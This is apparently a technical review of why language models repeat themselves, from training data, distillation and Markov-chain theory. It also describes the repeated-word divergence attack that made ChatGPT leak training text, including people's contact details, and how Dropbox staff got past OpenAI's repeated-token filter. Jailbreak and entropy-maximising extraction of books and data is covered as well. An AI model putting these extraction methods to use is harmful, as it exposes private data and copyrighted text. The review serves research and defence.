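Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argued for a simpler explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, that all these methods work by stopping the model from learning the repetition in its training text. They took five collections of text (Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, biomedical papers and other scientific papers) and sorted the passages in each by their share of duplicate two-token runs. They then divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive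 text under greedy decoding. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

The correlation could have another cause, because sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by subject and style. A list of football results, for example, repeats more than a biography. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the text the same. Whenever a two-token run occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid its occurrences from the model's attention with a probability of 60%, separately in each layer, so the model had to predict what followed without attending to the repeated words. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

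| Collection | Standard training (%) | Random tokens hidden (%) | Repeated tokens hidden (%) | Human text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Court opinions | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Web pages | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 |

The table gives the share of duplicate two-token runs in greedy output. Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones, which is good evidence that learning from repeated words causes much of the looping in these models. It also worsened perplexity on Wikipedia from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 when random tokens were hidden, because looking back at earlier words often helps predict the next one.

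Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated pairs of words in human-written articles. Almost half served a grammatical purpose, and the rest were split about equally between terms for the article's subject and stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence had little effect on the model's predictions for the grammatical words and stock phrases, but noticeably lowered the probability of subject words. In an article about the European lobster, for example, the species name "H. gammarus" is hard to guess until it has appeared once, after which the model can copy it from context.

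However, this result fits explanations based on training text and explanations based on copying circuits equally well, because hiding repeated tokens leaves the articles unchanged and prevents the model from being trained to copy.

The result doesn't rule out the likelihood objective as a cause either. Li and colleagues point out that their model still used maximum likelihood and repeated little, so the objective alone can't cause loops. But Welleck and colleagues kept the data fixed, changed the objective, and also got little repetition. We'd expect these results if loops need both the likelihood objective and repetition in the training data.

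Li and colleagues' attempt to reduce earlier methods to a single factor is less convincing. They retested ScaleGrad, a 2021 method that trains models to favour words not yet in the context, and it cut duplicate two-token runs from 47.1% to 12.5%. Restricting it to words that were repeated gave 17.5%, and applying it to an equal number of randomly chosen words gave 23.0%. Repeated words mattered more, but the random version still achieved about 70% of the full reduction. DITTO did much worse in their tests than in the original study, lowering duplicate four-token runs only from 32.6% to 28.3%. They used a smaller model, so DITTO's benefit may depend on model size or settings.

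### Scale, instruction tuning and duplicate documents

Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models avoid the problem. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a great deal. This is evidence that the findings from small models also apply to larger base models of that period, but it is weaker evidence about chat models, which have had further training.

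To study that further training, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on instructions paired with answers, then had it continue Wikipedia passages. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-token sequences in its output were duplicates. Training on Alpaca, a public set of mostly short instructions and answers, lowered this to 15.1%. Training on Wikipedia sentences rewritten in the same instruction format raised it to 54.1%, so the format alone doesn't prevent repetition. A mixture of the two sets gave 41.6%.

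Li and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition in the fine-tuning text, where duplicates made up 5.5% of Alpaca and 10.3% of the Wikipedia set. That may be right, but the two sets also differ in many other ways. Short texts also score lower on this measure, whatever their style. Fine-tuning on Alpaca may have helped by teaching the model to answer briefly and stop.

"Repeated data" can also mean whole documents that occur many times in the training data, without being repetitive themselves. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues made duplicate documents 10% of the training tokens for a model with 344 million parameters. At the most damaging number of copies, the model was only as good as one trained without duplicates using about 67% of the computation. A moderate number of copies did more harm than very many copies of a few documents.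 The study measured prediction error, not generated text, so it shows that duplicates waste computation but not whether they cause loops.

### Why loops returned in reasoning models

To find out why loops had come back, Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They took 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. These are the rates under greedy decoding:

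| Model | Responses that looped (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |

Every model looped less as the temperature rose, and loops largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. Larger models looped less within each family, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since one model with 32 billion parameters looped nine times as often as another of the same size. The rates also depend on the threshold for counting a loop. If a run of ten tokens occurring ten times counted, QwQ-32B's rate would be 49%. Pipis and colleagues inspected the additional cases and found that nearly all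 were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the model had to write repeatedly.

The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the two OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from it. In distillation, a common way to make small reasoning models, a student model learns to imitate text from a stronger teacher. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses, and its two students looped in 10% and 30%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop exactly as often as the teacher, so the excess must come from errors in what the students learned.

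Looping also tends to increase with problem difficulty. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly announced that they would present it, which could happen only on problems they had solved.

One trace shows how the student and teacher differ. On a problem about pairing letters into words, the smaller OpenThinker3 kept restating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations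 and only 1 of the student's.

### Two ways into a loop on a toy task

Pipis and colleagues built a small artificial task because in real reasoning it is hard to list the possible next steps, let alone their correct probabilities. The model sees a list of the connections in a network where a start point leads to a junction, which splits into five branches. It must write a walk from the start to a goal at the end of one branch. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3, so always taking the most probable step would lead straight to the goal.

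Choosing the right branch at the junction is hard, and ordinary training fails to teach it when the branches are four steps long. A model that can't tell five branches apart does best under maximum likelihood by dividing the 0.7 equally, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding picks the return every time it reaches the junction. In general, if the training walks go back with probability p and the model can't distinguish n branches, each branch gets (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, two branches would get 0.35 each and the model would advance, but three would get 0.23 each and it would loop.

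Pipis and colleagues use "risk aversion" to mean that the model spreads probability over the hard options but keeps it concentrated on the easy one. They confirmed this in a transformer with 85 million parameters. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, below the 20% expected from picking a branch at random, because many walks kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. When they shortened the branches to two steps, the same model learned which branch to take and didn't loop. Smaller networks looped even on this easier task, returning from the junction to the start about 10 times per test with two layers and 53 times with one. This matches the higher looping rates in small reasoning models.

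The mechanism requires training text in which going back is common and easy. Reasoning traces are full of steps like restating the problem, checking a result and starting again. This may be why several ordinary chat models looped much less than reasoning models from the same family.

A second experiment removed the difficulty by having each training walk take a random branch, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal wasn't there. The correct probability was therefore 0.2 for each branch on every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were close to this, but its small errors persisted, so the branch with the highest probability on one visit tended to have the highest on the next. Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most frequent branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

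The bias towards repeating a choice must lie partly in what the model had learned. Self-reinforcement may contribute, since each visit adds another example of the same choice to the context, but it cannot explain why the second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never selected, also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches eliminated greedy loops and raised accuracy to 100%.

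The first set-up on this task produced no self-reinforcement, meaning that the probability of returning to the start did not climb as a loop continued. When Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that went back and forth forever, the probability rose towards 1 the longer a loop lasted. Such a small share of looping examples was enough to produce the effect, which supports the argument of Li and colleagues that it comes from the data. It also suggests that training data would have to be cleaned extremely thoroughly to prevent it.

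### Does temperature cure the cause?

On the toy task, whether randomness is a real fix depends on how large the learning errors are. With small, persistent errors, every positive temperature tested raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness was a real fix in this case because the correct behaviour was itself random.

Randomness only concealed the problem when the model hadn't learned which choice to make. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 escaped the loop but then wandered. It reached the goal in 72% of tests and needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The open reasoning models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. If a monitor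 checked only for loops, raising the temperature would appear to solve the problem even though the model was still wasting computation.

It is uncertain how far the toy task explains real models. The traces are consistent with it, but Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several causes act at once in a real model and are hard to separate. They also retrained the toy models after a reader noticed an error in the handling of padding tokens. Retraining changed some results but not the main conclusions.

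### Training on the model's own output

If exposure bias causes loops, training a model on its own text should reduce them. On-policy distillation trains a student model this way. The student generates a response, a teacher model computes the probability of each token in context, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Training a student model on a teacher's judgments of the student's own output can make loops much worse. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, tracked a student on a fixed set of mathematics problems and found that the share of looping responses rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. In one response, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Training didn't correct this because the teacher judges each token given everything the student has already written, so after enough copies it also predicts another copy. When Yu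 and colleagues gave the teacher the beginnings of the student's loops and decoded greedily, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured disagreement between the two models by a factor of 63, which weakened the training signal where the student was looping.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern. The teacher scored long, repetitive responses highly even before training began, although it rarely wrote such responses itself. Excluding responses that reached the length limit reduced the problem, as did starting with a student already trained on ready-made examples. Yu and colleagues instead trained only on the tokens where student and teacher disagreed most, since the student learns nothing from tokens in a loop on which they agree. In their hardest setting, this cut the average response from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens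 and raised accuracy from about 7% to 20%.

These results narrow the exposure-bias explanation. Training a model on its own output helps only if the training signal still penalises loops. Sequence-level unlikelihood training also used the model's own text, and it worked because its loss explicitly penalised repeats. Yu and colleagues list Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the large open models whose developers use on-policy distillation. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* tested only small models on mathematics problems, so its experiments don't show whether training at that scale fails in the same way.

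## Forcing chat models to repeat a word: divergence and leaked training text

Outside researchers can query most commercial chat models but cannot retrain them or inspect their internal activity. Nasr and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat a word until it diverged under these limits, and published their preprint in November 2023. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), added tests of other models and a second attack. The control experiments in the two versions help separate the leak from the repetition that preceded it.

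### Finding copied text without the training data

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by merging four public training datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a 9-terabyte corpus. They indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. A program can find a string in this list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, which takes about 43 steps for nine trillion positions. They then applied the 50-token test to ChatGPT's output, looking for matches in the corpus.

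This test misses a good deal of copied text because ChatGPT's training data surely included pages that the corpus lacks. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, while the corpus contained only 70. False alarms should be much rarer because the test requires a long match.

They first measured how much ChatGPT leaked without any repetition. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo random five-token snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a copied passage, less than for any other model in the study. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but isn't built for conversation. These results suggested that ChatGPT had memorised very little, or that its chat training was preventing it from reproducing memorised text.

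### What the repeated word released

Asking the chat model to repeat a word endlessly raised the share of leaked training text in its output about 150-fold, to roughly 3%, more than three times the instruct model's rate. With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered over 10,000 different passages. The conference version reports 27,171 for the same budget. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, so a few frequently repeated texts did not inflate the total.

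The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Much of the rest was also boilerplate, such as copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries, but the output included whole poems, paragraphs from novels and contact details for dozens of real people. In a check of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the corpus. The conference version reports a narrower automatic search that looked only for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

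Nobody knows how much more ChatGPT could have leaked. A statistical estimate based on how often new passages appeared gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues suspected the total was in the hundreds of millions, but that figure assumes ChatGPT's leaks would follow the same curve as those of GPT-Neo 6B, a much smaller open model.

The amount of training text leaked depended heavily on the repeated word. Repeating "company" released 164 times as much as repeating "know", although each is a single token. Some words caused divergence less often, and others caused it but produced less copied text. Testing only one word could therefore make the same model look either safe or badly exposed.

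### Why the number of tokens matters

Only single-token words caused ChatGPT to leak training text. When the word took two or more tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly without diverging into other text or replied that repeating it would not be productive.

ChatGPT's interface did not show token probabilities, so Nasr and colleagues measured this effect on the instruct model, using 40 different words. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats.

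The longer words behave as self-reinforcement predicts, but for single tokens the effect breaks down after a few hundred copies. A frequency penalty is an unlikely explanation, although it could in principle stop a model from repeating a word. The penalty would build up just as quickly against each token of a two-token word, yet the model repeated those words thousands of times. Chat training is not the cause either, because base models and the non-conversational instruct model also diverge.

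### Divergence is common and leakage is rare

The conference version reports repetition tests on twelve open base models. All of them diverged, at rates as different as 32.3% for OPT with 1.3 billion parameters and 85.3% for Pythia with 1.4 billion, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how prone a model is to diverge. GPT-4 resisted the attack. Nasr and colleagues also ran 3,750 trials on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the text it copied came from just 23 documents.

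Google has since repeated the test on its own models, prompting them 3,750 times with 125 different single-token characters, according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Model | Runs that diverged | Copied text after divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 85.3% | in under 0.05% of cases |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of text |
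| Gemini 2.5 family | about 59% | about 0.2% of text |

LLaMA 65B also diverged and copied training text in under 0.14% of cases. The newer Gemini models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro but copied slightly less, so how often a model diverges is a poor guide to how much training text it leaks. When a Gemini model did not diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the request, so a low divergence rate does not necessarily show that a model can repeat a token reliably. Google notes that the copied text was often boilerplate code or web content.

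*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports a separate small test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The paper includes no attempt to extract training data.

The base models' low rates do not mean that they had memorised little, because repeating a word was clearly a worse way to make them leak training text than giving them an ordinary snippet of text. With random Wikipedia snippets as prompts, copied passages made up 0.45% of the tokens from Pythia 1.4B and 0.79% of those from LLaMA 65B, though these units differ from those in the table. For ChatGPT, repetition worked better than snippets. A plausible reason is that a base model already continues any text it receives, whereas ChatGPT first had to stop behaving like an assistant.

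### What chat training had hidden

Nasr and colleagues tested this explanation on the 1,000 longest memorised passages that ChatGPT had leaked. They gave ChatGPT and the instruct model each passage without its last 50 tokens and checked whether the model wrote those tokens exactly. ChatGPT did so in 3.5% of cases and the instruct model in 75%.

So chat training had mostly changed what ChatGPT would write, while the memorised text remained in the network. The result also suggests that the passages came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because both models could reproduce them even though OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two on different data. The 75% figure applies only to long passages that had already leaked, which are presumably among the most strongly memorised, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole training set either model could reproduce.

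Developers often test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training document and checking whether it continues the text correctly. On ChatGPT, this test would have missed over 90% of the passages the model had demonstrably memorised. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommended testing the base model as well.

The second attack removed the chat behaviour directly, without repetition. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train chat models to go back to continuing text. They prompted the models with Wikipedia snippets and excluded any match with the fine-tuning data. In the most effective version, copied passages made up 16.9% of ChatGPT's output, compared with 0.08% before fine-tuning and about 3% under the repetition attack. For GPT-4, which had resisted the repetition attack, the share rose from 0.60% to 11.35%.

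Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released both its base and chat versions. The 70-billion-parameter base model copied 4.11% of its output from training text, and the chat model copied none. After further fine-tuning, the chat model copied 1.44%. These results fit the view that the repeated word made ChatGPT leak training text mainly by breaking its chat behaviour, and that any other method of breaking that behaviour would also cause leaks.

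### Two conjectures about the cause

Nasr and colleagues present their explanations for ChatGPT's vulnerability as speculation. One is that ChatGPT may have memorised a lot of text because it was trained on the same data many times. A company that serves a model to millions of people saves money by training a smaller model for longer, and because good text is limited, this can mean making many full passes, or epochs, over the same data. Nasr and colleagues tested open models trained for between 1 and 44 epochs and found that more epochs led to more extractable text. OpenAI has not disclosed how many epochs ChatGPT's training included. This explanation, if correct, accounts for how much text ChatGPT could leak, but not for why repeating a word caused the leak.

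The other conjecture is that a long run of one token may affect the model in the same way as the special marker that separates documents in pretraining. Developers join several documents into one long training example and put this marker between them. The model learns to ignore everything before the marker because the documents are unrelated. Users cannot type the marker into ChatGPT, but if repetition has a similar effect inside the network, the model would behave as if a new document were beginning and stop following the instruction to repeat.

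To look for such an effect, the researchers examined LLaMA 7B, whose internal activity can be inspected. In its last layer, they compared the attention query at each repeated token with the query at the start-of-text marker. A query is the vector that determines which earlier positions an attention head draws on. The two queries rapidly became more alike as the repeats accumulated, but queries showed no such trend in ordinary text from the same model.

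This is a correlation, and nobody in the study altered the queries to see whether divergence would stop. LLaMA 7B also diverged without emitting training data, so resembling a document boundary is not enough to cause a leak. A complete reset is also hard to reconcile with what ChatGPT leaked. Prompts containing "book" or "poem" produced passages from novels and complete poems, and obscene words tended to produce obscene text. If the model had disregarded everything before the apparent boundary, the repeated word could not have influenced the output. The reset may be partial, weakening the instruction but preserving the word's associations.

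Nasr and colleagues say they cannot explain why only single tokens have this effect. Yona and colleagues trace divergence to attention sinks but say it remains unclear how the sinks lead to leaked training data.

### OpenAI's filter and the Dropbox tests

The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that contained many copies of a single token. Such a filter blocks certain inputs without changing the model. According to the conference version, OpenAI has patched the original attack, but the general problem of divergence remains.

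Dropbox, which was using OpenAI's models in its products, had already noticed that repeated text could make the models ignore instructions. In one test, its staff put 16,000 copies of a word between two questions. The repetition caused GPT-3.5 to ignore the first question and then, without being asked to repeat anything, repeat a single sentence until it reached its length limit.

*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, January 2024) found that OpenAI's filter did not cover repeated strings of two tokens. A prompt filled with one such string led GPT-3.5 to produce documentation for a software tool. A different string led GPT-4 to produce part of the Book of Genesis, though not every time. In a longer version of the GPT-4 test, the output ended with one verse repeating in a loop.

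This evidence of copying is weaker, by the usual standard, than the evidence for the original attack. The four matching stretches of documentation contained 43, 37, 21 and 11 tokens, each too short to pass the 50-token test alone. The Genesis passage closely followed a 2016 translation but was not identical to it. Both strings were also related to their results, so they may have worked partly by suggesting a topic. The first contained the name of the software tool, and the second contained a word for a young woman and produced the chapter in which Abraham's servant meets Rebekah. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both findings as training data extraction vulnerabilities.

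The Dropbox results can be reconciled with the finding that words of several tokens never cause divergence, because the two groups used different prompts. Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the copies itself, whereas Breitenbach and Wood filled the prompt with thousands of copies. The leaks that followed were not strictly divergence, since the models had not first carried out a repetitive task. When Breitenbach and Wood instead gave GPT-4 a short request to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it did so for more than 10,700 tokens, until the connection timed out after ten minutes. Both groups therefore found that models could keep writing a multi-token phrase without difficulty.

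Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January 2024. By 29 January, OpenAI's filter also rejected repeated strings of several tokens. OpenAI added a time limit for very long replies, though it did not confirm that such replies were a bug.

### The rise in entropy before a leak

Most diverging outputs contain no copied text, so researchers have looked for a sign that distinguishes the leaks. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B, each telling it to repeat a token. The model diverged on 78% of them. They report that token-level entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before memorised text appeared, but did not do so before meaningless divergence or during plain repetition. They claim that this rise is necessary for a leak, saying that its absence "appears to preclude" one, but they do not claim that it is sufficient.

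The repetition experiment gives very little support to the claim that entropy always rises before a leak. Repetition produced an exact 50-token copy in only one of the 500 runs (0.2%). In the one leak the paper illustrates, the model stopped repeating a currency symbol and began to recite Psalm 23. One example can show only that entropy sometimes rises before a leak.

The researchers also tested other kinds of prompt, comparing average entropy over the five tokens before each memorised passage with that over the first five tokens of outputs containing no such passage. With prompts made of random tokens, the average was 6.64 bits before memorised passages and 6.10 bits in the other outputs, equivalent to choosing among about 100 and 69 equally likely tokens. For fine-tuned models given Wikipedia snippets, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits, equivalent to about 148 and 14 tokens.

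The second gap is large, but it comes from comparing different positions in the text. The first five tokens of a reply follow directly from the prompt, while a memorised passage may begin much later, after the output has diverged. A fair control would use the same position in outputs that diverged without copying anything. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether every leak followed a rise.

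A simpler explanation for the rise is that a model that stops repeating has to start some new text, and the first words of a new text could be almost anything. Entropy would then increase at any change of subject, whether or not the next passage was memorised. The claim that the rise is necessary also can't apply to every kind of leak. When the instruct model completed 75% of the known passages, it had been given their beginnings, so its entropy was probably low, though nobody measured it.

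Deliberately increasing a model's uncertainty is a better test of whether uncertainty contributes to leaks. Ko and colleagues searched by computer for short inputs that made a model's predictions as uncertain as possible. The table shows the percentage of 500 outputs that contained an exact 50-token copy of training text.

| Input | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
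| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Input optimised for high entropy | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

The optimised inputs produced about twice as many leaks as random tokens in the two larger models and five times as many in the smallest. This is reasonable evidence that uncertainty, or something that accompanies it, makes copying more likely in base models. High entropy is not sufficient, though, because most of the optimised inputs still leaked nothing. The evidence that the uncertainty has to be sustained is weaker. When the researchers maximised entropy only at the end of the input, LLaMA 65B leaked slightly more often, at 16.4%, though the other two models leaked less.

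On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, however, high-entropy inputs led to exact copies in 1.2% of outputs, the same rate as random tokens. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to weaken its chat behaviour, the rates rose to 3.0% for high-entropy inputs and 2.4% for random tokens, so most of the increase came from the fine-tuning. Repeating a word produced no exact copies from any of the three chat models they tested, so ChatGPT's vulnerability in 2023 was not a general property of chat models.

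Entropy seems to fall as a loop begins and, in the available cases, to rise before the model outputs copied text. Either change could serve as an alarm only if it rarely occurs in harmless output.

### Whole books without a loop

Production models can also leak far longer passages when nobody asks them to repeat anything. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening words of a novel, asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more.

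They measured the share of the book that the model reproduced in order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. In two cases the models refused to begin, and the researchers used a jailbreak, an input altered to get around a model's refusals. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Jailbreak used |
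|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

By comparison, the longest passage from the repetition attack on ChatGPT was about 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words. Even GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter, reproduced about 3,200 words in total. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had finished collecting their training data. None of the four models could continue its opening.

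These are the best results from single runs, with different settings for each model, so they are not a ranking of the models by risk. The researchers mainly chose books that another model had memorised well, according to an earlier study. Even so, most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Harry Potter is an extreme case, probably because so many copies and quotations of it are online.

The method also requires the attacker to know which text to look for. The repetition attack needed no such knowledge, so it turned up the contact details of people the researchers had never heard of. An attack that reveals text the attacker didn't know to look for may be more worrying for privacy than one that recovers a famous novel, even if it reveals much less.

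Repetition was a nuisance in the book experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated text it had already written, so the researchers applied frequency and presence penalties, and the amount of text they recovered varied considerably with the settings. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* was nearly complete but contained many duplicated passages. In these cases the models were already copying when they began to repeat themselves, whereas in the ChatGPT attack the repetition came first.

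In Gemini 2.5 Pro's model family, only about 0.2% of the text after divergence was copied. Google also found, in a sample of over 700,000 training documents, that its newer models memorised long passages much less often than older ones. Both findings are compatible with the recovery of three quarters of a novel, because a model with a low average rate of memorisation can still have memorised almost all of a few texts. A monitor that checked only for long runs of a repeated word would have missed that leak, since the request and most of the output were ordinary prose.

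## Mathematical accounts of loops and of repeated input

Mathematical work on repetition deals with two separate problems. Researchers study why a model's output loops back to the same words by analyzing the probabilities that link one word to the next. To study why a long run of one input token makes a model lose whatever came before it, they analyze how attention averages over a long context. Both approaches simplify the transformer heavily, so it matters which simplifications each result depends on.

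### Loops in a Markov chain

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) models text as a Markov chain, in which each word's probability depends only on the word before it. The paper defines the inflow into a word as the sum, over every word in the vocabulary, of the probability that the given word comes next. A word with high inflow is easy to return to, and each return is a chance to repeat what followed it last time.

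This invented chain has a vocabulary of three words:

| Current word | "and" next | "sea" next | "wind" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| sea | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| wind | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Inflow (column total) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose a model's vocabulary is "wind", "and" and "sea", and it predicts each word only from the one before. Starting from "wind", greedy decoding could write "wind and sea and sea and sea" forever. Some loop is unavoidable because greedy decoding always follows a given word with the same successor. With three words, one must recur within three steps, and the words that followed it then repeat in the same order. A larger vocabulary can only delay the loop. Attackers can look for similar cycles in real models, using inputs known as non-halting queries.

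Under sampling, the chain has a 0.64 chance of returning to "and" in two steps. It can go through "sea" (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or "wind" (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28). The same calculation gives 0.43 for "sea" and 0.35 for "wind", so in this example the chain is also more likely to return to words with more inflow. The chain can return to a word without repeating a phrase. Starting from "and", the chance of writing "sea and sea and" next is 0.36², or about 0.13.

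Fu and colleagues combined returns of different lengths into a single number, the average repetition probability:

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) ÷ cᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of transition probabilities, and c is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The term tr(B²ᵏ) is the sum of each word's chance of recurring 2k steps later. In the example, sampling gives c = 8/3 and R ≈ 0.78. Under greedy decoding, c is 1 and every term equals 2, so the sum is infinite. Despite its name, R is therefore an index of repetition and not a probability.

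Fu and colleagues concluded that language itself causes repetition, because too many words lead to the same next word. Their mathematics supports this only indirectly. They proved that R has an upper bound that rises with inflow, but a higher bound only allows more repetition and doesn't guarantee it.

They also tested the idea by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which removes some of the inflow. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 15.6% of the n-grams in the output were repeats with merging, compared with 19.5% with nucleus sampling at settings that made the text about equally predictable. Li and colleagues later found that merging only the pairs that were repetitive in the training text worked as well, so inflow may matter mainly as a sign of repetitive data.

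To extend the theory to real models, Fu and colleagues assumed that a model's probabilities differ from those of a fixed chain only by small, independent errors that average zero, and that c is greater than 4. The extension therefore doesn't cover self-reinforcement or greedy decoding, the two conditions most closely associated with loops. Self-reinforcement violates the first assumption because it pushes probabilities steadily in one direction, and greedy decoding violates the second.

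Many real loops can't be produced by a chain that remembers only one word. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang et al., 2024) shows GPT-2 repeating a sentence that contains the words "represent the language in a way that is consistent with the rules". The word "the" is followed first by "language" and then by "rules". A greedy chain would follow it with the same word every time, so GPT-2 must have used earlier context to stay in the loop.

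### How long a loop lasts

Suppose that after each copy of a word, a model writes another copy with a constant probability p. The expected number of copies, including the first, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

This gives 10 copies for p = 0.9, 100 for p = 0.99 and 1,000 for p = 0.999, so when p is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the expected number of copies. For a phrase, p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has p ≈ 0.90 and an expected run of about ten copies. For an expected run of 1,000 copies, each token would need a probability of about 0.9999.

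Self-reinforcement makes p rise with each copy, so a calculation based on the first few copies underestimates how long the loop will last. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop is 0.1 after the first copy and halves after every further copy. These chances add up to only 0.2, and the loop has about an 81% chance of never ending. If the chance of leaving instead stops falling at 0.001, the loop must end eventually, but it lasts about 1,000 more copies on average from that point. Real loops are probably closer to this second case, because Xu and colleagues found that the probability of another copy levels off.

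### Deriving self-reinforcement from attention

Fu's chain has fixed probabilities and so cannot show self-reinforcement. Ildiz and colleagues studied a model with a single attention layer, no information about word order, and a rule that samples each token in proportion to the attention it receives. They proved that it behaves like a Markov chain whose probabilities change with the context. If the last token is i, the probability that j comes next is

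P(j) = mⱼπᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ mₖπᵢₖ

where πᵢⱼ is a fixed transition probability and mⱼ is the share of the context that token j already occupies. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 whatever came before. If A and B fill equal shares of the context, A comes next with probability 0.6. If A fills 60% of the context, its probability rises to 0.69, and if it fills 90%, to 0.93. Every A makes the next one more likely.

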